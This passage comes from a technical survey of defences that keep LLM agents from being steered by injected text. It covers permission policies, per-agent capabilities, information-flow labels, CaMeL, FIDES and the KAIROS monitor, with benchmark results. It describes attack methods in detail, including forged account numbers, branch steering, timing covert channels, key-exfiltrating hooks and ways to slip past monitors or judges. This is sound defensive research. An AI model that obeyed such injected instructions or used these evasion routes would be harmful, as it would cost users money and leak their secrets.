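$$V_t = \{\, i \in F_t : \text{tool } i \text{ is low-risk, or } \alpha_i \subseteq s_t \,\},$$

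where $\alpha_i$ contains the facts that authorise tool $i$. If nothing passes, the mechanism shows a tool that can establish a missing fact. If no trusted tool can do so, it shows no risky tool and asks for outside help. For the money-transfer tool, the required fact is that someone has confirmed the payment. An agent reading bill.txt would see the file reader first, then the confirmation step, and only then the transfer tool.

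They tested this on their benchmark, RiskGate, with 240 injection attempts for each method. The first agent was a simple program that obeyed every injection it could. With all 100 or so tools visible, every attack succeeded. Showing only the tools needed next reduced the success rate to 25%, and requiring authorisation reduced it to zero, while the agent still completed every task. When the penalty was too small, at $\lambda = 0.5$, the route often ran through a risky shortcut that the mechanism then kept closed, and half the tasks that needed an authorised risky action failed.

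Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B, had the same rates as the simple program, 25% and zero. This suggests that the experiment tested the filter rather than the models. A model can't use a tool that the harness blocks, so the zero rate follows almost by definition once the contracts are right.

The contracts are therefore where this design can fail. The facts that count as authorisation must come from trusted steps, such as the user's confirmation or verified metadata. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that the defence fails if injected text can set one of these facts. They also do not claim to stop the agent from passing bad arguments to an authorised tool. If the user confirms "pay the bill" without seeing an account number, the transfer tool becomes visible and the agent can send the money to any account.

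### Rules about arguments

Progent controls arguments directly through a policy, which is a list of rules that each allow or forbid calls to one tool when the call's arguments meet certain conditions. A rule might allow the agent to read emails only when it asks for the latest 20, or to send a message only when the recipient is Alice. Rules that forbid calls take priority over rules that allow them, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The check is ordinary code, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

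A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything else. As the agent works, a model may propose changes. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent applies a new policy $P'$ automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

An SMT solver, a program that decides questions about logical formulas, checks this condition. Any change that would allow a new call is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink, even if the agent or the policy writer has read hostile text.

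On AgentDojo, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On ASB, another benchmark of injection attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent largely kept its ability to finish ordinary tasks on both benchmarks. With Claude Sonnet 4, a more resistant model, the rate on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

These headline results depend little on the guarantee about shrinking permissions. To represent a careless user, Shi, He and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, so the solver's result made no difference. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which by itself cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Rejecting every expansion was the most secure automatic setting, and human review of the first policy and every expansion cut the rate to zero. The AgentDojo tests also allowed non-sensitive,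 read-only tools in every task, so they provide little evidence about limiting what an agent can read.

The attacks that survived on ASB mostly used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. A policy written from the request alone can't distinguish between them, but rules written by people who knew which tools to trust stopped all of these attacks. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for depending on policies that are error-prone to write by hand, and warns that updates based on hostile tool results may loosen the limits. The solver addresses the second criticism only if someone reviews the expansions properly.

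PAuth aims for the same precision without a separate policy. Submitting a task implicitly authorises only the specific operations it implies. *Beyond OAuth* reports that PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call, both on AgentDojo and with OpenClaw. Surapani and colleagues caution that dividing a task into operations can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may grant broader privileges than the user intended.

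### Different authority for each helper

Even a policy that fits the task exactly can be too broad when several agents share it. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) describe a developer who asks for failing tests to be fixed. One agent, the runner, runs the tests, and another, the patcher, edits the code. An attacker has planted a notice in the test output that a signing key has changed, with a replacement key that the attacker controls. The task requires permission to edit source code, so a shared policy must grant it to both agents, and the runner can then use it to install the attacker's key.

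Their system, CapScope, fixes a ceiling for the whole task first. A language model reads the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and proposes which paths the agents may read, which they may write, and which commands they may run. Ordinary code checks the proposal and stores the result outside the conversation, where no agent can change it. When the coordinating agent hands work to a helper, it requests a set of rights $C'$, to which the host may add some that the helper's role requires. The helper receives

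$$\{\, c' \in C' : c' \preceq c \ \text{ for some } c \in D \,\},$$

where $D$ is the ceiling and $c' \preceq c$ means that $c'$ is the same kind of right and no broader. The runner gets the right to run tests but not to write files. It can still read the planted message and attempt the edit, and CapScope refuses the call.

Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small Python repairs. They planted injections in five places, such as a README file or the test output, and used the model Qwen3.5-Flash. Each arrangement had 75 runs:

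| Arrangement | Runs where the attack took effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| Separate rights for each agent (CapScope) | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions barely helped because the attacks looked like ordinary work on the project. Fitting the policy to the task prevented some of them. Giving each agent separate rights brought the largest improvement, without further reducing the number of completed repairs. Runs with separate rights took longer, partly because agents often retried refused actions. Five runs hit the 15-minute limit, which raised the mean; the median was 208 seconds.

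All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that the agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that a helper can receive broader rights than its subtask needs, and that injected text can influence which rights the coordinating agent requests for it, though the ceiling still applies in both cases. CapScope also can't control what a permitted command does internally. Running the tests executes the project's own code, so an outsider who can change that code needs no further permission unless a sandbox contains it.

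### What the policy writer may read

CapScope's policy writer never receives a file's contents, and Progent bases its first policy only on the user's request. If the policy writer read bill.txt, the injected paragraph could cause it to add a rule allowing email, and the outsider's text would become part of the trusted computing base.

However, some tasks cannot be specified until the agent has read a tool's output. In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. That request justifies only a search for the email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be sent over Slack, which requires three more tools. One of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Both requests reach the agent as email text, and distinguishing them requires knowing what the user meant to delegate to Alice.

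Refusing all new rights is safe but leaves Alice's tasks undone. Two of CapScope's seven failed repairs happened because the initial ceiling omitted the right to edit a file that needed repair. A system can also ask a person to decide, but that has its own problems. For a follow-up such as the GitLab summary, Christodorescu and colleagues consider erasing the agent's context and deriving a new policy from the new request. This keeps the issue's text away from the policy writer, but the agent loses everything it has learned.

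Another approach is to grant a broad right early and narrow it as information arrives. In Progent's example, after someone approves Slack messages, a lookup returns the user's Slack name, "alice", and Progent automatically restricts messages to that name. Narrowing never allows anything new, but it can preserve the wrong permission. If a hostile output had supplied the attacker's name instead, the solver would have accepted that restriction too, and the agent could then have messaged only the attacker. An outsider could also attack availability by using narrowing to remove a right the task needs.

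Expansions made up only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo. The share may be higher in real use, since benchmark prompts often specify the task more fully than real users do.

### The policy for the bill

The request "pay the bill in bill.txt" names a file and implies one payment. It doesn't mention email, so the policy writer leaves that tool out. It also gives no amount or payee, so the limits on the payment have to come from the user's standing rules, which allow up to £500 a day to accounts on an approved list $L$. If the user has already spent $s$ pounds today, the first policy allows

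$$A(P_1) = \{\text{read}(\text{bill.txt})\} \cup \{\text{pay}(a, m) : a \in L,\ 0 < m \le 500 - s\}.$$

The agent reads the file and finds a demand for £240 to account $b$. Suppose $b$ is on the approved list and the limit has room for the payment. The policy can then shrink to

$$A(P_2) = \{\text{pay}(b, 240)\},$$

and the solver accepts the change because $A(P_2)$ lies inside $A(P_1)$. The right to read the file goes too, since the agent has finished with it. An injected request to email other files fails because no rule allows email, and a request for a second payment to an outsider fails because only $b$ remains. The rule should disappear after the payment, or the agent could pay the same bill twice. Progent's rules examine the arguments of a single call, so another component, such as the payment program, has to keep count.

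This policy still takes the amount from the bill. If an outsider changed £240 to £480, both policies would allow the payment, although the money would go to a supplier the user had approved.

Now suppose $b$ is a new account. The payment lies outside $A(P_1)$, so allowing it would be an expansion based only on the bill. MiniScope could request the bank's general payment permission, which would cover every account, including $b$. Iyer and Suresh Babu's mechanism would hide the transfer tool until someone confirmed the payment. Progent would request approval, and CapScope, if extended to payments, would block the transfer. None of them can determine from the request and the file whether $b$ belongs to the supplier.

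## Keeping tool outputs from steering the agent

Suppose the user asks the agent to "pay the bill in bill.txt and email my accountant my new balance". To do the whole job, the agent needs a secret (the balance) and two channels that carry data out (email and the payment reference, which the supplier will see). A rule about arguments could limit the reference to at most ten digits, but "4471" satisfies that rule whether it is the invoice number from the bill or the user's balance in pounds. An access check cannot distinguish the two payments, because they differ only in where the digits came from.

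To tell these payments apart, a system has to follow data from its source to its destination. Information-flow control does this by attaching a label to each value and updating the labels as the agent works. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends adding it to least-privilege access control, which still determines which tools the agent has.

### Labels and the two checks

A label has two parts. The integrity part records whether an outsider could have influenced the value, and the confidentiality part lists who may read it. When the agent derives a value $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the result keeps the lower integrity and the stricter secrecy. If $I$ is 1 for trusted values and 0 for untrusted ones, and $R$ is the set of permitted readers, then

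$$I(z) = \min(I(x), I(y)), \qquad R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y).$$

In an example from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), users A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, so only B and C may read text that draws on both.

Ordinary code makes two checks before a tool call. The integrity check requires the values that steer the call to be trusted. Hempel and colleagues include the destination, the recipient and the command to run, but not every value, since a summary of an email has to contain some of the email's text. The confidentiality check applies when a call sends data $d$ to a set of recipients $Q$, and requires

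$$Q \subseteq R(d).$$

In the example, the bill is untrusted, and the user, the supplier and the accountant may read it. The balance comes from the bank, so it is trusted, and only the user and the accountant may read it.

| Call | Integrity check | Confidentiality check |
|---|---|---|
| Email the balance to the accountant, as the user asked | Passes | Passes |
| Email the balance to a stranger, as text in the bill requests | Fails: the bill chose the call and the recipient | Fails: the stranger may not read the balance |
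| Pay the account named in the bill, with the invoice number as the reference | Fails: the account number comes from the bill | Passes |
| Pay the same account, with the balance as the reference | Fails: the account number comes from the bill | Fails: the supplier may not read the balance |

The confidentiality check can now distinguish an invoice number from a balance with the same digits. But the integrity check rejects a genuine bill as well as a forged one, because both account numbers carry the same label. If a designer relaxes it to cover only the decision to make a payment, and not the payment's arguments, both bills pass.

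Designers also have to decide how to combine the checks. Costa and colleagues let an email go out if it passes either one. A user may want to send a document to someone who has never had access to it, and if no untrusted text influenced the decision, the system can assume the user meant to send it. The confidentiality check alone does not stop injections. A hijacked agent could still send the accountant nonsense, but the check would keep it from sending the balance to a stranger.

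Labels are easy to track through ordinary code, but a language model computes its output from its whole context. It is therefore safest to assume that everything the model writes carries the combined label of everything it has read. Once the agent had read the bill, even the email to the accountant would count as untrusted.

The three designs below avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. Willison described the idea in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged model can call tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. Training alone has not removed the need for this separation. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) cites GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, which consistently got around the defences of GPT-5.5.

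### CaMeL: a program written before anything reads the file

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) turns the user's request into a program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes and extends the design.

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the whole program before any tool runs.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It labels the output of every call with its sources and its permitted readers.
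3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns only a value.
4. Before a tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against the policy for that tool.

The program for the payment might look like this:

```
text    = read_file("bill.txt")
account = ask_reader(text, "payee's account number")
amount  = ask_reader(text, "amount due")
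send_money(account, amount)
```

An injected paragraph can't make this finished program send an extra email, but it can still make the quarantined model return a wrong account number or amount.

The privileged model is still a trusted component. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL assumes a trustworthy user, planner and set of tools. CaMeL therefore does not protect against malicious tool descriptions, because the planner reads them.

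Two later projects do some of the checking before the program runs. *CaMeLoT* (2026) passes CaMeL's program to a model checker, which verifies rules about the order of tool calls. It leaves confidentiality checks to the interpreter, because who may read a value may not be known until the tool returns it. CaMeL allows only a subset of Python, without recursion or functions defined by the model, so that its interpreter can track every value. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the agent instead writes ordinary Scala, and the compiler rejects any program in which a function that handles classified data could also print, write a file or use the network.

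CaMeL stops almost every injection in AgentDojo, but studies differ on how much it reduces task completion. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's utility on AgentDojo as still high. In a later comparison by Hempel and colleagues, with nobody available to approve blocked calls, CaMeL completed 38.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% for an undefended agent.

### FIDES: labels inside the planning loop

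FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. The loop labels the whole conversation, initially as trusted.

1. When a tool output arrives, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the conversation. It moves any field that would lower the conversation's label into a variable, and the model sees only the variable's name.
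2. The model can pass that name to another tool. FIDES substitutes the contents, with their label, just before the call.
3. If the model needs a fact from the hidden text, it can put a question to a quarantined model. The answer goes into another variable.
4. If the model has to read the text itself to decide what to do next, it can open the variable, and the conversation then takes on the label of the contents.
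5. Ordinary code checks the labels before each call and refuses calls that break the policy.

To pay the bill, the model uses the quarantined model to extract the account number and the amount, then passes them to the payment tool as two variables whose contents it never sees. The decision to pay is trusted because the model made it without seeing the bill, but both arguments are untrusted.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, marking a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The table compares FIDES with an ordinary agent, with and without the label checks. The last four columns give the percentage of tasks completed when there were no attacks.

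| Agent | Successful injections | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks stop the attacks, and the variables let the agent complete some of the work that the checks would otherwise block. Hiding text without any checks let 21 injections through, because the model could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside. A stronger model uses the variables better. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES with checks completed about 61% of tasks, averaged over the four groups. That was about 16 percentage points more than the ordinary agent with checks, but still well below the roughly 84% that o1 completed with no protection.

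The result of zero successful injections has two caveats. First, the policy for the payment tool checked the decision to pay but not the labels of the arguments, so it would have allowed a payment to a forged account number. Second, Costa and colleagues excluded some attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful, including one that made the agent recommend a destination the attacker chose. They reasoned that this changed only the agent's text, not its calls, and that the text was still labeled untrusted. However, a user might still book a trip based on that recommendation.

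FIDES also protects secrets only from direct copying. If the agent pays the supplier today when the balance is above £1,000 and waits until Friday otherwise, the supplier can learn something about the balance from the payment's timing, even though the payment contains no data from it. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent has read a secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that such leaks can be efficient in agents, where data and control are interchangeable, and proves a stronger guarantee that covers them. That guarantee accounts for the model's randomness but doesn't cover what an observer can learn from whether a run finishes.

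### Prompt Flow Integrity: two agents with different privileges

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) separates planning from reading and applies least privilege. A trusted agent holds a credential for all the user's tools, while an untrusted agent holds one that reaches only harmless tools, or none.

1. The trusted agent calls the file reader. The system stores the text and gives the agent an identifier, such as #DATA0.
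2. The trusted agent starts an untrusted agent, hands it #DATA0, and asks for the account number and the amount.
3. The untrusted agent reads the real text. Its answers return as #DATA1 and #DATA2.
4. The trusted agent calls the payment tool with those identifiers.
5. Because the untrusted agent could not have made this payment itself, the system stops and shows the user the actual values, where they came from and what the agent is about to do with them.

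The last step follows a rule that addresses the confused deputy problem. An outsider shouldn't be able to use text to make the trusted agent do what the untrusted agent isn't allowed to do. The system raises a similar alert when the trusted agent tries to read untrusted text as instructions, such as an installation guide from the web. If the user approves, the text enters the trusted agent's context.

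Kim and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo and on a set of command-line tasks, and added attacks that supply false data instead of instructions. Attackers succeeded on 39% to 81% of AgentDojo tasks against an undefended agent, depending on the model, and on none with the defence. The share of tasks that the agent completed while resisting attack rose from 12.4% to 61.9%. When they switched off the alerts and the route for approving instructions, to imitate an earlier design called f-secure, this share was 40.2%.

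These results count an attack as defeated once the user gets an alert, so the zero depends on the user making the right choice. Kim and colleagues also report no false alarms, but they count an alert about a genuine bill as correct because its account number came from an untrusted file. The system raised 1.49 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asked before every tool call. Users can choose to always trust a source, but a forged bill from that source would then raise no alert.

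On AgentDojo, the defence took 63% longer and used 91% more tokens. On the command-line tasks, it took more than three times as long, partly because the trusted agent kept issuing new commands whenever the untrusted agent failed to answer. In many of the tasks it lost, the trusted agent used an identifier that did not exist. The models dated from 2024, so current ones would probably make this mistake less often.

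### Labels accumulate

A conversation's label can only get worse. If $I_t$ and $R_t$ are the integrity and permitted readers of the context at step $t$, and the model reads the output $o_t$, then

$$I_{t+1} = \min(I_t, I(o_t)), \qquad R_{t+1} = R_t \cap R(o_t).$$

Once an agent reads a single untrusted sentence, every later decision it makes counts as untrusted. After it reads emails from ten correspondents, the user may be the only person allowed to see what it writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this "label explosion", where every piece of data ends up labelled as "everything" and the labels no longer distinguish anything. The effect appeared in the FIDES tests, where the ordinary agent's banking score fell from 98.8% to 37.5% when the checks were on.

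Variables postpone the problem until the model has to open one. Several proposals try to limit what happens then. FIDES can restrict the form of the quarantined model's answer and add that form to the label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice from a list of $k$ options carries at most

$$\log_2 k$$

bits, which leaves little room for an injected instruction. A policy could therefore let the agent open a yes-or-no answer and still make bookings afterwards. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the user wants a hotel only if its rating is above 4, so the planner needs one bit from the reviews and never has to read them. The outsider may still control that bit, and a planner that asks many such questions reveals itself to more bits of influence.

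Other researchers try to make the labels more precise. Siddiqui and colleagues, as described by Costa and colleagues, look for the messages that influenced an answer, then generate the answer again from those messages alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much information an output contains about each input. It also suggests trusting signed documentation, or code changes from an authenticated maintainer, more than anonymous text. Graded labels would let agents complete more tasks, but an estimate of influence can be wrong, and attackers would look for cases where it is.

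Cai and Wen (2026) argue instead, in *Ghost in the Agent*, that existing tracking misses some of the ways untrusted text influences an agent. The agent can paraphrase hostile text, make a decision because of it, or store it in memory and use it in a later session. Their system, NeuroTaint, looks for all three and substantially outperformed FIDES at detecting flows from untrusted sources to sensitive actions in 400 scenarios. However, it works offline, so it can only help someone investigate a payment after the fact, not prevent it.

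The dual LLM pattern denies the quarantined model all tools, but the system in *Language-Based Agent Control* lets a helper agent call tools even after reading untrusted text, as long as each call satisfies the label rules. For example, the helper could look something up after reading the bill but could not send money.

### Tasks that unfold

Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if a fixed sequence of tool calls completes it regardless of what the tools return. The Progent example, in which the agent carries out the tasks in Alice's email, is data dependent. A complete plan written in advance works for data-independent tasks but often fails for data-dependent ones.

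AgentDojo contains few tasks that would expose this weakness. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan. One of the others is to pay the bill in the file bill-december-2023.txt, where the request already implies the two calls, reading the file and making the payment. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of the 97 as data dependent, probably because they count tasks such as the hotel booking, where a planner could write down both outcomes beforehand.

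Li and colleagues therefore built AgentDyn, which has 60 tasks that all require replanning and 560 injection cases. Each task also includes at least one useful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the models that Li and colleagues tested, and no attacks succeeded. Because CaMeL completed no tasks, the lack of successful attacks is not evidence of security. Li and colleagues attribute these failures to CaMeL's fixed plan. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own tests on AgentDyn because CaMeL also needs extensive policies for each group of tasks.

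Christodorescu and colleagues give another example of a useful change of plan. An agent summarising GitLab issue 745 may discover that the issue depends on another one, and a good summary would then cover both. They think this differs from an injection in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Operating systems and browsers face a similar problem with plug-ins and scripts, which they confine to a sandbox with limited permissions. Agents mostly have neither such a sandbox nor a reliable record of an instruction's source.

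One response is to plan for more possibilities in advance. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner never sees the screen, but it writes a program with many branches, such as one that checks for a cookie banner and closes it if there is one. A quarantined model examines the screen and returns the results of these checks. The average program had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each program never ran.

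They report that this design keeps up to 57% of the performance of a frontier model. They tested it on 109 tasks from the computer-use benchmark OSWorld, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, and counted a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. The design completed 28% of the tasks on the first attempt. That rate matters more for tasks like paying a bill, where retrying can do harm, than for tasks like changing a font size.

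The other approach is to plan one step at a time, as FIDES does. Foerster and colleagues found that FIDES completed a similar share of tasks to the CaMeL-based version when both used the same planning method. But FIDES sent the whole history to the planner at every step, so it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The CaMeL-based version used 1.88 times as many.

### Correct plans with wrong values

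Isolating the planner does not prevent argument corruption, as Foerster and colleagues showed with an attack they call branch steering. An advertisement on a web page imitates a cookie banner. The program includes a step to find and close such banners, so the quarantined model reports the advertisement's position, and the agent clicks on it and arrives at the attacker's site without taking any action outside the plan. Their system had no label rules for arguments because a click at a given position has no fixed meaning for a rule to use. They tried having a second model confirm what the first had seen, but were able to fool both.

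The bill has the same weakness, and restricting the form of the answer helps less than it did with the hotel. If the quarantined model may return only an eight-digit account number, its answer carries at most about 27 bits. That is too little for a paragraph of instructions but enough to specify any account the outsider chooses.

A label rule that covers arguments would block this payment, but also every genuine payment to an account taken from a bill. The usual solution is endorsement, in which someone examines an untrusted value and marks it as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, an agent based on FIDES that can request endorsement. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. PRUDENTIA also gives the planner information about the labels and policies, so the planner can avoid opening a variable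 when it can do the task another way.

On AgentDojo with o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without human involvement, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 interventions over all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user would always answer correctly. Endorsing the email is also a bigger commitment than approving one action. If the list has an eleventh item that the user overlooks, endorsing the email makes that item trusted too, whereas separate approvals would have shown it to the user as a separate action.

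PRUDENTIA deliberately omits a matching option that would let the user release a secret in general, because whether someone should see a private document depends on the situation. Instead, it requests approval for each call that would send one.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes endorsement much narrower. The system protects an agent's long-term memory, and a user or a checking model endorses one exact value for one named tool. The paper includes a computer-checked proof that every argument reaching a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or endorsed in exactly that form for that tool. This guarantee holds even if the agent changes its plan after seeing endorsed text, so it does not depend on a fixed program.

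The endorsement does not cover the purpose, the time or the other arguments of a call. If the user has endorsed the supplier's account for one payment and the figure £900 for another, a later call that sends £900 to the supplier satisfies the theorem. Jiang and colleagues also state that trust in their system depends on where a value came from and who authorised it, not on whether it is true. If a user endorses the forged account number, it becomes a trusted value, and the agent can use it for later payments without asking again.

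## Checking each effect before it leaves the system

The rules and labels described so far apply to named tool calls, such as a payment with an account number and an amount. Many agents also have a tool that runs any command on the computer. The bill-paying agent could use that tool to run a short script that contacts the bank directly. A checker that examines only tool calls would then receive a request to run a file, with no account number in it. Complete mediation has to cover every route to the bank, so it matters where the check happens.

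### Where the check can sit

| Place of the check | What is visible there when the agent pays a bill | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The payment tool, the account number and the amount | A script that contacts the bank without the payment tool |
| Web request | The request to the bank, and the meaning of its fields if someone has documented them | Changes to local files, and programs outside the browser |
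| File and network boundary of a virtual machine | Every file change and every network request | What a request means, since it arrives as an address and some values |

Rules are easiest to write for tool calls, because each argument has a name and a type. But they cover only the tools that the agent declares. Users can add one version of Progent without changing the agent, though Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this version doesn't protect the agent's built-in tools. Christodorescu and colleagues trace the problem to missing layers. A conventional computer can check actions at the boundaries between its kernel, processes and network, whereas an agent goes straight from a prompt to a tool call.

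Browser agents have the opposite problem, because their tool calls are all visible but reveal very little about their effects. A click at position (246, 1023) may open an email or delete it, depending on the page. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a browser agent off Hacker News by blocking direct navigation to the site, but the agent reached it by searching for it and clicking on the result.

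The ceLLMate system checks the requests that the agent's browser sends to a website's server. Adding a login key to a GitLab account produces the same kind of request to the same address whichever buttons the agent clicks. The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap" that lists these requests and their meanings, so a policy can let the agent check out on Amazon only if the total is below $50. ceLLMate blocked the injection attacks in the WASP benchmark and increased the running time by 7.25% to 15%.

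The design depends on websites publishing these sitemaps and assumes that the agent can't open local files or change the browser's settings. It doesn't track whether untrusted text led to a request, so a payment to the forged account goes through if the policy allows payments to new accounts.

### KAIROS: confinement and authorisation

KAIROS, which Hempel and colleagues published in October 2026, uses a monitor to check effects at an even lower level. The agent, its tools, its memory and every process it starts run inside a small virtual machine. Three channels lead out: the user's working directory, the network, and the terminal where the user types the task and reads the answer. Whether the agent uses a tool call, a shell command or a script, its effects reach the monitor as file operations and network requests. The agent needs no modification, so the method also works for closed-source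 products.

The trusted computing base consists of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host computer. Hempel and colleagues assume that everything inside the virtual machine may be completely hostile. They make one exception for agents that use a model on a company's servers. The monitor lets that traffic through, so the design assumes that the model provider isn't working with the attacker. Running the model inside the virtual machine would make that assumption unnecessary.

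KAIROS separates two properties, one of which is confinement. Under confinement, every effect passes the monitor on its way out, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside the system. These guarantees hold however the agent behaves, but they do not cover escapes from the virtual machine, covert channels or attacks on availability.

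KAIROS does not guarantee authorisation, which means releasing the right effects. A hijacked agent usually acts as a confused deputy, misusing files and network access that it legitimately has. Confinement ensures that a forged payment reaches the monitor, but the monitor still has to identify it as forged.

### Release, refuse or defer

For each effect $e_i$, the monitor applies a rule to the effect and to the record $\sigma_{i-1}$ of everything that has crossed the boundary so far:

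$$\delta(\sigma_{i-1}, e_i) = \begin{cases} \text{refuse} & \text{if an explicit rule forbids } e_i, \\ \text{release} & \text{if } e_i \text{ passes both label checks}, \\ \text{defer} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The label checks are the ones for integrity and confidentiality. Let $G(e_i)$ be the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient, and $T_{i-1}$ the values that the agent has received from trusted sources. Let $\ell(e_i)$ be the sensitivity of the data in the effect and $\mathrm{clr}(e_i)$ the highest sensitivity that its destination may receive. The effect passes when

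$$G(e_i) \subseteq T_{i-1} \quad \text{and} \quad \ell(e_i) \le \mathrm{clr}(e_i).$$

CaMeL's interpreter attaches a label to each value and carries it along. KAIROS can't do this because the values pass through a model it cannot inspect. Instead, it compares text at the boundary. A value counts as trusted if it equals one from the user's request or another trusted source, ignoring capitalisation and spaces. An effect counts as carrying sensitive data if any piece of text from a sensitive source appears in it. If the user's balance and the invoice number are both 4471, KAIROS holds a harmless payment reference that CaMeL could recognise as the invoice number.

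Deferral is for effects that look the same in legitimate work and in an attack. Hempel and colleagues describe a programming agent following an online guide to setting up a project. One step is to install a hook, a script that runs whenever the developer commits a change. Many legitimate guides include this step, so refusing every hook would block ordinary work. KAIROS holds the new file and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits a change, the hook runs inside the virtual machine and tries to send the developer's private key to an outside server. The policy refuses that request, and the attempt is good evidence for discarding the hook too.

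How the monitor holds an effect depends on its type:

- It stages a file change by writing it to a separate layer on top of the working directory. The agent works with the changed file, while the real directory stays as it was.
- It stalls a request that would change something on another server, and gives the agent a stand-in reply.
- It can't delay a request that fetches information, because the agent needs the real answer. Someone has to decide before the request leaves.

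The agent's later actions may depend on a held effect, so the monitor groups that effect with the later ones and settles them together. It must settle them by the end of the task, or earlier if something based on a stand-in reply is about to leave the system. After a refusal, the monitor discards the held changes and tells the agent that they never took effect, but it can't erase the stand-in reply from the agent's context.

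A second judge decides the effects that the policy defers. The judge is a separate language model by default, but it can be a person. It receives the user's task, the policy, the origin of each value and the untrusted text behind the effect. It has no tools and can release only deferred effects, so it can't overturn a refusal. If its answer is missing or malformed, the monitor refuses the effect.

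Hempel and colleagues place the judge outside the TCB for confinement. By the hostile-component test, it is inside the TCB for authorisation, because anyone who controlled it could release every deferred effect. An attacker can try to gain that control by writing text that the judge may read.

### Paying the bill through KAIROS

Suppose the policy names the bank as a permitted destination and declares the user's list of approved accounts trusted, but not the bill.

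1. The agent reads bill.txt, and the monitor records the contents as untrusted.
2. The agent sends a payment request to the bank. If the account number is on the approved list and the request contains no sensitive data, the monitor releases it without consulting the judge.
3. If the account is new, no trusted value matches it. The monitor stalls the request, and the agent receives a stand-in reply.
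4. When the agent finishes, or tries to email a receipt based on that reply, the judge has to decide. It learns that the account number was "supplied by read_file:bill.txt, not by the user's message".

An injected request to email the user's other files is also deferred, because the recipient's address comes from the bill. The judge has good reason to refuse it, since the user asked only for a payment. But with the forged bill, the judge sees the same task and the same kinds of file and payment as with a genuine bill. If it releases genuine payments to new accounts, it will release the forged payment too.

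### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office settings, and 629 cases that combine a task with an injection. Hempel and colleagues ran seven configurations on it, with GPT-4.1 as the agent in all of them and also as the judge in KAIROS. Nobody was available to approve blocked actions. All results are percentages.

| Defence | Attack success | Benign utility | Tasks completed under attack | Combined score |
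|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 82.7 | 59.8 | 43.8 |
| Marking tool outputs as data (spotlighting) | 49.2 | 81.7 | 54.2 | 41.5 |
| Repeating the user's request (sandwiching) | 44.6 | 87.6 | 63.7 | 48.5 |
| Injection detector | 9.5 | 40.1 | 24.0 | 36.3 |
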